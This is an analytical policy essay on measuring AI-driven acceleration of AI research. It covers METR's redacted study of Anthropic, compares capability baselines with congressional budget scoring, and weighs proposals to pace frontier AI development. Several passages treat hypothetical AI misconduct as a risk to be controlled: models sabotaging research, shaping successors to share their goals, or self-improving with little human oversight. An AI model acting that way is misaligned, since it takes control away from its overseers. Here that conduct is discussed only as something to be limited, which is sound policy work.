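Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use a count of code instead of the polls. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions or his conclusion. In the simple model above, doubling labour would raise the overall pace by only about 20%, so an eightfold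 increase in code is compatible with a fairly small acceleration.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

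The public can see the AECI estimate and its interval, and can test different reference slopes, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. A reader who thinks the right figure is 50% cannot determine which figure is right. With 50%, AI's contribution would bring the pace to 1.45 times the old rate instead of 1.72.

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable for research methods, but it seems weaker for a list of past index scores or a breakdown of the 80% into broad causes, since these would help critics more than competitors.

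The redactions are not evidence against METR's conclusion, because METR had seen the missing material and still thought a doubling likely. It also reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. A second group with the same access might therefore have reached a noticeably different figure.

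### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the same report was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two". METR was right, since no existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

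*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing to trace how quickly the company's position then changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. By 2 November it had added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

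Cotra concluded on 6 November that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Her reading is plausible if "about twice" qualifies as a doubling and the whole acceleration counts. It is harder to defend if progress has to be twice as fast as in the best earlier period, or twice as fast as it would be today without AI. METR itself thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

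The last condition, that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration, is also uncertain. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the result.

Anthropic could meet the threshold without observing a doubling because the policy also covers an expected doubling. The day before the announcement, it had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the announcement, which concerned the expected trend rather than a released model. Zinner defends using expectations by arguing that test scores lag behind the research that produces them. By the time several models have confirmed a steeper slope, the company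 may have been working at the new pace for a year.

A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a slope. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study, and in the filing it did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company could abuse the freedom to omit such details by forecasting a slowdown whenever its recent scores were too high. An agreement that allows forecasts should therefore require companies to submit them in advance, with dates and expected scores, so that an evaluator can compare them with the results.

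Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans for that stage include ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Hyperdimensional argues that AI which helps people build better AI is an ordinary case of a technology contributing to its own improvement, and should not be banned. In its view, the danger would come from AI that plans and builds its successor with little human control, and METR's study contains almost no evidence of this. METR was told that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A ratio of slopes cannot show whether a speed-up came from AI assistance or from autonomous work.

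McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement about the threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

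## How budget offices score a change against a baseline

To estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, METR had to judge how fast the research would have gone without it. The US Congress faces a similar problem whenever it changes a tax or a benefit, because the cost of the change depends on what the government would otherwise have collected and spent. Congress has written rules for this comparison into law and pays a permanent office to apply them. Even so, two scores of one 2025 tax law differed by almost $3.8 trillion.

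### Two projections and a difference

The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, is a nonpartisan agency that Congress set up under a law of 1974 to estimate the cost of legislation. It regularly projects federal revenues, spending and deficits for the next ten years, on the assumption that current laws stay in place. This projection is the baseline, which CBO calls a benchmark for assessing proposed changes in policy. To score a bill, CBO estimates how the budget would look with the bill in force:

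score = projected deficit with the bill − projected deficit in the baseline

A deficit is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue, so a positive score means more borrowing. If the baseline deficit is $1,000 billion, and a bill would cut taxes by $100 billion and spending by $30 billion, the score is +$70 billion.

The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which serves both chambers of Congress, estimate the effects of tax changes. By law, their revenue estimates are the official ones, and CBO includes them in its scores. The estimates are very detailed. JCT's *Estimated Revenue Effects of Tax Provisions*, a table for the Senate's 2025 tax bill, has a separate line even for the limit on deducting gambling losses, worth $1.1 billion over ten years.

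The baseline follows current law, with some exceptions, rather than forecasting what Congress will do. Section 257 of the deficit-control act of 1985, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*, lists the exceptions. CBO must assume that most spending programmes costing more than $50 million a year will continue after they expire. It must also assume that the government will pay Social Security pensions in full after the fund that pays for them runs out, and that expiring taxes on fuel and air travel, which pay into similar funds, will stay. But it assumes that an ordinary temporary tax cut will end on the date set in law.

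These exceptions accounted for $3.1 trillion of the deficits that CBO had projected for 2026–2035, according to its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). Continuing expired programmes added $1.8 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for food aid. Paying pensions and highway costs in full added $1.7 trillion, and keeping the expiring taxes subtracted $0.4 trillion.

### One tax law, two baselines

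In 2017 Congress cut taxes, but many of the cuts were due to end after 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, made most of them permanent. It also added new tax cuts and money for border security, and reduced spending elsewhere.

Under the old law, taxes would have risen in 2026, so keeping them low costs the government that extra revenue. Senate Republicans preferred a current-policy baseline, which assumes the 2017 tax cuts continue, so keeping the cuts costs nothing relative to that baseline.

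The table shows the change in deficits over 2025–2034 against each baseline. The scores for the whole Senate bill come from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and those for its tax section come from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). For the final act, the score against CBO's own baseline comes from CBO (2025), and the score against the other baseline comes from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

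| | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, June 2025 | Nearly +$3.3 trillion | −$508 billion |
| Tax section of the Senate bill | Nearly +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Act as signed | +$3,394 billion | −$366 billion |

For both the Senate bill and the final act, the two scores differ by about $3.8 trillion. The projected deficit with the bill is the same in both calculations, so the gap is the difference between the baselines, and adding or subtracting it converts one score into the other. According to CBO's score of the Senate bill (2025), the difference comes from the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, which JCT estimated and the scorekeepers included in one of the baselines.

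Even on the current-policy baseline, CBO projected that the Senate bill would increase deficits by $492 billion over the first five years, then reduce them by about $1 trillion over the next five.

The choice of baseline had legal consequences. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. According to the House Budget Committee Democrats (2025), the Senate's plan allowed its Finance Committee to increase the deficit by $1.5 trillion. Senate rules also restrict provisions that add to deficits after the ten-year period. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO about both limits. CBO replied that the tax section would add more than $1.5 trillion to the deficit and raise deficits after 2034 when measured against CBO's own baseline, but would do neither when measured against the current-policy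 baseline.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, produced a third figure, also on a current-policy baseline. Its *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) puts the act's score at −$1.4 trillion. That score covers one more year than CBO's, but even over CBO's ten years, OMB's estimated saving is $1.1 trillion, three times CBO's. Agreeing to use a current-policy baseline therefore doesn't settle the number unless the parties also agree on which policies continue and who estimates their cost.

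### Who had the authority to choose

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose the baseline for the Senate. The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair to decide if Trump tax cuts* quotes his claim that section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act let him "determine baseline numbers for spending and revenue". He argued that earlier chairs had used the same power to tell CBO and JCT how to adjust their scoring. The budget resolution that Congress passed for 2025 also gave him explicit authority to include the 2017 tax cuts in the baseline. A House rule gives the Budget Committee chair there a similar role, according to Budget Counsel's *CBA (Contents)*.

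Brookings called the Senate's plan a departure from the norm. People who had worked with the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, said she had expressed scepticism about using a current-policy baseline for reconciliation.

CBO calculated the score that Graham wanted and also published the other one. Its independence protected the arithmetic and let the public see how far apart the two scores were, but the majority alone decided which score to use.

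Graham's side had a reasonable argument that CBO's baseline is inconsistent, because renewing food aid costs nothing against it while renewing a tax cut costs trillions. Before the act passed, the Concord Coalition also thought Congress would most likely extend the 2017 cuts, which would make current policy the better forecast. Democrats on the House Budget Committee accused Republicans of fraudulently claiming that the tax cuts were free.

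The Democrats' objection is stronger, because a current-policy baseline can leave out part of the cost of a temporary tax cut. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. Congress passes it for five years, with a score of $500 billion, then extends it for another five. On a current-policy baseline the extension scores zero, so the two scores add up to $500 billion even though the government has lost $1,000 billion. On a current-law baseline the extension also scores $500 billion, and each year is counted once. Current policy may be a better guide to next year's taxes, but using it as the baseline makes it harder to hold Congress to account for its decisions.

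### Expiry dates, shifted payments and instructions

Congress can lower a bill's score in several ways without changing much in practice. One is to give a tax cut an expiry date, as the 2025 act does. The American Action Forum reports that making temporary parts of the act permanent would add $858 billion, bringing its total cost, including interest, to $5 trillion.

Congress can also move money across the edge of the ten-year period. If a $10 billion payment is due on 30 September of the tenth year, the last day of the US government's fiscal year, delaying it by one day moves it into the eleventh. The score improves by $10 billion, although the government pays the same amount. A different timing problem arises when a bill puts its costs early and its savings late. The savings count in full, but a later Congress can cancel them before they begin.

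Congress can also instruct the scorekeepers directly. A 2017 spending law, quoted by Budget Counsel, required CBO and OMB to record the baseline for a welfare programme at its level before certain transfers. Standing rules can have similar effects. In 2025 Congress took back $20.2 billion that the tax authority would have used for enforcement. OMB expected this to reduce tax collections, but a scoring rule under the 1985 act required it to leave the loss out of its running total.

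### Including the economy's response

A conventional score can allow for people buying fewer cigarettes when the cigarette tax rises, but it keeps the size of the economy fixed and leaves out interest on the extra debt. Supporters of a tax cut often object that lower taxes will make the economy grow and so bring in more revenue. Economists call this effect budgetary feedback, and they call scoring that includes it dynamic scoring.

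House rules require CBO and JCT to include economic feedback in their estimates for major bills where practicable. For the House's version of the 2025 act, the estimate with feedback took longer than the conventional score and showed a larger increase in deficits. According to CBO's summary in beSpacific's *H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the bill would have added $2.4 trillion to deficits before interest, and its economic effects would have reduced this by only $85 billion. But the bill would also have raised interest rates, adding $441 billion to payments on the debt the government already expected to have, according to Fortune (2025). The total came to $2.8 trillion.

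The final act has several correct costs, depending on what the score includes.

| What the estimate includes | Period | Added to deficits |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional score | 2025–2034 | $3.4 trillion |
| Interest on the extra debt | 2025–2034 | $4.1 trillion |
| Interest and the economy's response | 2025–2034 | $4.2 trillion |
| Interest and the economy's response, one year later | 2026–2035 | $4.7 trillion |

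The second figure is from a report listed by CBO, the third from AEI's summary of CBO's dynamic estimates, and the last from CBO's February 2026 budget outlook. AEI notes that growth would save $280 billion, while higher interest rates would cost $405 billion. Including this economic feedback therefore raised the act's estimated cost slightly, and moving the period by one year changed the estimate more.

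CBO (2026) estimates feedback in the first years by calculating how much a policy changes demand for goods and services, then multiplying this by a factor for the knock-on effects. It assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all of any extra income in the year they receive it, while other households spend two cents of each extra dollar of expected lifetime income. In CBO's central estimate, an extra $100 billion of demand raises output by $115 billion over a year, with a low estimate of $38 billion and a high estimate of $190 billion. Over two years, the central figure falls to $50 billion because the Federal Reserve reacts and output later drops below where it would have been.

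For later years, CBO uses a different model, which covers investment, productivity and people's willingness to work. From 2027, CBO gives the short-term model less weight each year. CBO says its results are subject to significant uncertainty, even though economists have studied the effects it estimates for decades.

### The running scorecard

A score measures one bill, so the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) requires a running total to stop Congress from raising the deficit through many bills. As CBO (2025) explains, OMB adds up the effects of new laws on taxes and on spending that doesn't need yearly approval. It averages these effects over five years and over ten, and enters each average on its own scorecard for every year of the period. If either scorecard shows a net cost when Congress ends its yearly session, OMB must order automatic spending cuts equal to the larger amount.

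OMB calculated that the laws of the 2025 session added $2,646 billion to deficits through 2030, an average of $529 billion a year over five years, and $4,440 billion through 2035, an average of $444 billion a year over ten. It used the baseline that PAYGO requires for these totals. Next to them it put the President's preferred figure of −$1.4 trillion, with a footnote explaining why the Administration thought that figure fairer.

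No cuts followed, because in November 2025 Congress passed a spending law that set both scorecards to zero for all years, as it had done the year before. Congress had also exempted parts of that law, and of a spending law from March, from the scorecards. Representative Andrew Clyde, in a question that CBO published with its answer, compared this to running up a trillion-dollar credit card bill each year and then shredding the statement. CBO replied that OMB, not CBO, enforces PAYGO and generally uses its own estimates.

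The penalty was also too large to carry out. In August, CBO had estimated that the tax act alone would require cuts of $415 billion in 2026. The law limits cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, to 4%, or $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and many programmes for people on low incomes. About $120 billion could be cut from other programmes, so OMB could legally have made only 40% of the required cuts. Congress was never likely to allow cuts on that scale, so the threat did little to restrain it.

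### Scoring a training run

The same structure fits AI training. This is an analogy, with no legal force, but most of the parts have a close match.

| Budget scoring | AI training |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Reference, such as the parent model or a projected trend |
| Score | Increment |
| Economic feedback | Help that a model gives to research on later models |
| PAYGO scorecard | Adding up changes since the last tested model |
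| Expiry dates | Temporary exemptions that later count as normal |
| Shifted payments | Finishing a run just before the reference date |
| Instructions to scorekeepers | Rules that exclude a type of computation |

Model B, with 160 points on the capability index, can have at least four scores.

| Reference | Value when B arrives | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, Model A | 155 | +5 |
| Agreed snapshot | 150 | +10 |
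| Trend of 15 points a year, starting from A | 160 | 0 |
| Frontier model | 162 | −2 |

B came four months after A, so the trend value is A's 155 points plus a third of the yearly 15, or 160. As with the tax act, the model being scored doesn't change, so the scores differ by exactly as much as the references do. If a regulator publishes all four values, readers can see the +5 even when a company reports only the zero.

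Each score suits a different decision. The +5 measures what the work on B added, so it is the most useful for deciding whether B needs new tests. The +10 also includes the five points by which A was already ahead of the snapshot, whoever built A. It suits a limit on total progress since an agreed date, but it would be unfair to hold B's developer responsible for all of it. The −2 means that B doesn't extend the frontier, although B may still be dangerous. Budgets have no real equivalent to this score, since Congress doesn't judge a deficit by comparing it with other countries' deficits.

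Scoring on-trend progress as zero is the closest match to the current-policy baseline, because continuing as before counts as no change. If a developer stays on the trend for three years after A, its model will have 200 points, and each version will have scored zero. This is acceptable if the only aim is to detect acceleration. But if an agreement is meant to slow progress, this baseline would not count progress at the existing pace, just as Graham's baseline counted no cost for continuing the existing tax cuts.

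A trend score also depends on where each new line starts. Suppose B had reached 164 points, four above the trend. If the regulator draws the next line from B, the four extra points no longer count, much as when Congress clears its scorecard. If the line continues from A, the next model has to gain less than usual to return to the trend. The regulator also needs to set the slope. With a trend of 7.5 points a year, B's actual result would score +2.5 instead of zero.

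#### Counting the help that models give to research

Feedback matters more for AI than for most tax laws if models increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose B adds five points directly and also makes its developer's research 10% faster for a year. If the normal pace is 15 points a year, the faster research adds about 1.5 points through later models, so B's dynamic score is about +6.5.

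Adding such scores over several models can count the same gain twice. The capability of the next model, C, includes the 1.5 points that came from B's help, so attributing those points to B and then measuring C against B would double-count them. CBO avoids this with enacted laws by putting their economic effects into its next baseline. A regulator who attributed 1.5 points to B would likewise have to raise C's reference by 1.5.

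CBO also has far better evidence for its feedback estimates than anyone has for the 10% in this example. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI based largely on evidence that the public cannot see. Until such estimates improve, a regulator would do better to keep the direct increment as the official score and publish the feedback separately, with a range. CBO also separated the two for the 2025 act, publishing the conventional score first and the dynamic estimate later.

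#### Two conventions worth borrowing

Budget scorekeepers have to decide how to count policies that are still uncertain. When an administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically includes half of its expected effect in the baseline, then the whole effect once the regulation is final. It includes nothing for a statement of intent. A regulator could treat announced models the same way. If the frontier is at 162 points and another developer formally notifies the regulator of a model it expects to reach 168, the frontier reference would rise by half the difference, to 165, until the model has been tested. B's score against it would be −5. Using half is arbitrary, but it is easy to apply, and nobody can choose the fraction to suit a particular model.

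CBO also sets a cutoff date for its baseline. For the 2025 act, it agreed with the budget committees to count court rulings and government actions only up to 10 April. This kept the baseline fixed while Congress worked on the bill, but it left out later changes to tariffs and immigration policy, which CBO says will make actual results differ from its estimates. An AI regulator who fixed the reference on a set date would likewise give up some accuracy so that developers know what the regulator will compare them with.

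### Where the analogy fails

Dollar estimates for different parts of a bill can be added together with little error. In the final score of the 2025 act, interactions between its main sections changed the total by only $3 billion out of $3.4 trillion, according to CBO. Capability points may not add up this way. If two teams each raise A by five points, and both gains come from better coding, merging their versions might give 6 points rather than 10. Adding five-point gains at five companies to get 25 points of progress is also meaningless. A running scorecard therefore works only along one line of models, where the total is the difference between the latest version and the last tested one. FLOP can be added across companies, so a shared limit on computing would be closer to a real budget if everyone used the same counting boundary.

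A dollar of borrowing counts the same in a budget score whether it pays for a hospital or a border wall, but five index points carry different risks depending on whether they come mostly from mathematics or mostly from hacking. Publishing results for separate fields next to the total, as JCT does for each provision, could partly address this.

Another difference is that outsiders can check a budget score. The Senate Budget Committee posted the text of its bill on 27 June 2025, and CBO published a score the next day. Anyone who doubted the score could read the same text and make their own estimate. Outsiders cannot inspect a training run like this, and a developer that wants to protect its methods has good reasons not to let them. CBO can also score a bill before Congress votes on it, but before a training run starts there is no model to test, so a regulator would have only the planned compute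 and a forecast.

Once both models exist, however, testers can run A and B side by side and measure the difference. B's +5 is therefore a comparison of two measurements, although both have errors. CBO's score remains a comparison of two projections, because nobody can observe the 2030 deficit in a world where the 2017 tax cuts expired. Testers can compare B directly with the parent, the snapshot or the frontier, but not with the trend, because no model exists that shows what normal progress would have produced by B's release date.

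The sources of error also differ. In its primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) lists six common ones, including vague wording in a bill, too little data, the way people respond to a new law, and dependence on future events. Vague wording and future events are not a problem when a model is already available for testing, but people's responses are a problem in both cases. Taxpayers rearrange their affairs when a tax changes, and developers could train for the index if their freedom to build depended on it. The developers' response is worse because it would make the index itself less reliable, as well as the forecast.

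AI has no equivalent of CBO, an office with a legal duty to score every important change and no stake in the result. METR studied Anthropic because Anthropic let it, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. A similar office for AI would be valuable, but the 2025 dispute suggests it would not be enough. CBO was competent and independent, and its baseline was grounded in law, yet a committee chairman could choose another baseline for the decision that mattered. The law setting up an AI office would have to specify the reference and who may change it, preferably people whose own plans the reference does not constrain.

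CBO at least made the alternative estimate easy to find. Merkley, whose party had lost the argument over the baseline, asked CBO for an estimate using the old one and received it on 29 June, two days after the bill appeared. A critic who thinks Anthropic chose too slow a reference period can redo part of the calculation from published scores, but has no public office to ask for the rest.

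## Using and checking the measurements in limits on AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. By the end of November, a group of forecasters and the heads of the two leading companies had proposed limits. An official would have to measure quite different things to enforce each one.

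The proposals define pacing differently. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a country reach a given level of capability. Amodei, writing in September, used it to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. A test score and a date are enough to check a capability schedule, but checking pacing in Amodei's sense requires someone to judge whether safeguards are good enough.

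### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, running finished models for outside customers. With no compute left for training, nobody would need to compare a new model with an old one. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could still stockpile training data for later, and that their researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has better rules ready.

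Alternatively, companies could spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and at least 25% on safety research with published code and results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because of the publication requirement, the regulator wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used the published share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could use. The AI Futures Project would start the published share at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. Otherwise an outside firm could produce reinforcement learning rollouts for a developer while appearing to be an ordinary customer.

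Suppose a developer's chips perform 10^27 FLOP a month. The 5% allowed for capability research is 5×10^25 FLOP a month, so Model B's reinforcement learning would take more than a month, and all the work in the wide count would take more than two and a half months. If customers actually used 65% of the compute instead of the reported 70%, the developer would have twice as much for capability research as the rule allows. Auditors would therefore need to measure the large shares very accurately. The rule also doesn't limit total compute, so a company with four times as many chips gets four times as much research compute. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capability as well, with something like Epoch's index plus some private tests, and to adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

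Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could restrict which models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a model should be allowed to help only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably also get each model before the developer's researchers could use it. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

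Dates are easy to check, but developers often change a model after finishing it. If a day of fine-tuning did not restart the nine months, the regulator would have to limit the size of such changes and would be measuring increments again. A strict rule that any change to the parameters restarts the nine months avoids this problem. The rule places little burden on the developer, which can keep using the old version unchanged.

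The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on risk would be best if a government could run it competently. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a set period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, the limit is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If all three stayed at that limit for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. The group's illustrative figures are 75% if AI development continued at full speed and around 40% under this system. The group admits the limit is enormously high and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

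A risk ceiling can be applied without measuring how far a new model goes beyond the reference. A developer with a much better model could go ahead if it had good evidence of safety, while one with a small upgrade might have to stop. However, two assessors who agree on every test score could still give risk estimates that differ tenfold, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show whose estimates are better calibrated. METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no such numerical estimates.

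### Amodei's waiting periods

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He compared it with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but outsiders have no comparable way to see how fast a company's research is going.

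On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For the speed limit, he suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Diario TI explains that during the wait, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work.

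Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

For each delay, the table shows how many points on the capability index a model would fall behind the newest one by the time researchers could use it.

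| Delay | Progress of 15 points a year | Progress of 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 60–90 days | 2.5–3.7 points | 4.9–7.4 points |
| Nine months | 11.3 points | 22.5 points |

A fixed delay holds back more capability when progress is faster, even if nobody measures the speed. But 14 days is very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026), who wants development stopped, imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

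#### Deciding what advances the frontier

Suppose a company's Model B is five points ahead of its Model A but two behind another company's leading model. B advances the frontier if that means the developer's own best model, but not if it means the best model from any company, in which case B can start work on its successor at once. The developer's own best model is the better reference for a limit on self-improvement, because the danger is that B speeds up the company's research compared with the model the company used before.

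A general index may also be the wrong measure, because B could trail the leading model overall and still be the best at designing experiments or writing training code. The 14-day wait should therefore depend mainly on tests of AI research. If the result is uncertain, the developer should wait, because a needless delay of that length does it little harm.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so Anthropic's 14-day wait could be over before any outsider knew whether it applied. It would be safer to apply the wait to every new model until tests show that it does not advance the frontier. The rule also needs to define when training ends. Otherwise, a developer could use an intermediate version for research while continuing to train, and start the 14 days only when it called the model finished.

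The proposed law would require a longer wait for a model that is "much more capable", which is a vaguer test and one that companies would have a stronger reason to dispute. B's five-point gain might or might not meet it. To keep companies from splitting a large gain into small ones, the regulator could compare each model with the last one that had served the full wait.

Amodei would also let regulators block models that exceed certain capability thresholds unless safeguards have improved to match. He prefers this to caps on compute but doesn't specify the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. The agency could compare a model with a fixed threshold and wouldn't need to measure an increment over a reference. Deciding whether safeguards have kept up is harder, because there is no scale for working out how much monitoring must improve to offset a five-point gain in capability.

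Anthropic had circulated a much narrower draft law in Congress, and the draft became public in October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model under the draft. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### Limits based on people or on automated research

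Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for an evolving limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that they did not specify a numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

Human ability is an awkward reference. METR's time horizon already compares models with people, but only on tasks that people can finish, so it could not measure how far a model exceeds everyone. People also do better with AI tools, so if the limit depends on what they can do with AI help, each new model could raise the limit for the next. People without AI would be a steadier reference, but a less relevant one if what matters is whether people can supervise AI with every tool they have. With the limits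 on prediction loss that Pachocki proposed, OpenAI could at least specify a number.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued for thresholds on automated research. One possible measure is Anthropic's index, on which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. A limit on this share would not need a past trend or a rival's model as a reference. But a company could keep the share low by having a person approve each of the model's plans. Research could also speed up a great deal while people still led it, as METR found at Anthropic, where most of the gain came from AI assistance.

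Some politicians consider all of these limits too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would also require measurement, since someone would have to decide, preferably before training, whether a planned model would be too powerful to control.

### What rules without an increment give up

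| Proposal | What someone has to measure | Increment needed? | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | How companies use compute | No | All frontier training, even for safer models |
| Minimum shares | How companies use compute | Only to adjust the shares | Control over total research compute |
| Nine-month lag | Dates and uses of models | No, if any change restarts the clock | Help from newer models, even when harmless |
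| Risk ceiling | Assessed risk | No | Results that others can reproduce |
| Amodei's waiting periods | Capability, dates and uses | Yes | Certainty about which models must wait |
| Capability thresholds | Capability and safeguards | No | A reliable answer before training |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Capability relative to people | Yes, against people | A stable reference |
| Threshold on automated research | Share of research done by AI | No | Control over AI assistance to people |

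Limits on inputs are attractive because a regulator can enforce them before a new model exists. They don't account for better algorithms, though, so a developer's 5% of compute would achieve more each year. Less compute for experiments would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, but nobody knows by how much.

The AI Futures Project says fixed shares also slow development at the wrong time. Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks it would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and models can help more with safety research. Compared with minimum shares, the nine-month lag would allow faster progress early on and slower progress later.

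A rule based on increments can respond to what models can do, but it needs good tests and a decision about the reference, and both take time. It makes sense to enforce limits on compute day to day and use increments to adjust them a few times a year, as the AI Futures Project suggests for the minimum shares. A two-point error on the index might then change the next quarter's shares slightly, whereas under a rule with a five-point threshold it could stop a training run.

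### Who can check what

Infobae reports that the embedded evaluators Amodei has in mind would have desks, badges and company computers, permissions similar to those of the internal risk teams, and direct contact with staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

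The table compares what they could confirm with what other checkers could. Auditors here are outsiders who inspect selected records without working inside the company. Telemetry means automatic measurements from the data centre.

| Checker | Operations | Lineage | Test scores | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, from records of each job | Yes, from saved versions and data records | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes, on a secret text |
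| Auditors | Partly, from samples | Partly, from samples | Only the developer's results | Only the developer's results |
| Government testers | No | No | Yes, including secret tests | Only with access to token probabilities |
| Data-centre telemetry | Yes, in total | No | No | No |

Telemetry can supply the figures for a hardware-based estimate of compute, but it is much worse at showing what the computation was for. Reinforcement learning rollouts and responses to customers are both produced by forward passes, so they can look alike from outside. To enforce the 70% share, an auditor would have to match the measurements with customer accounts and bills. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, which record traffic between machines, but warns that careless use could expose customers' data. Telemetry also misses chips in places nobody monitors.

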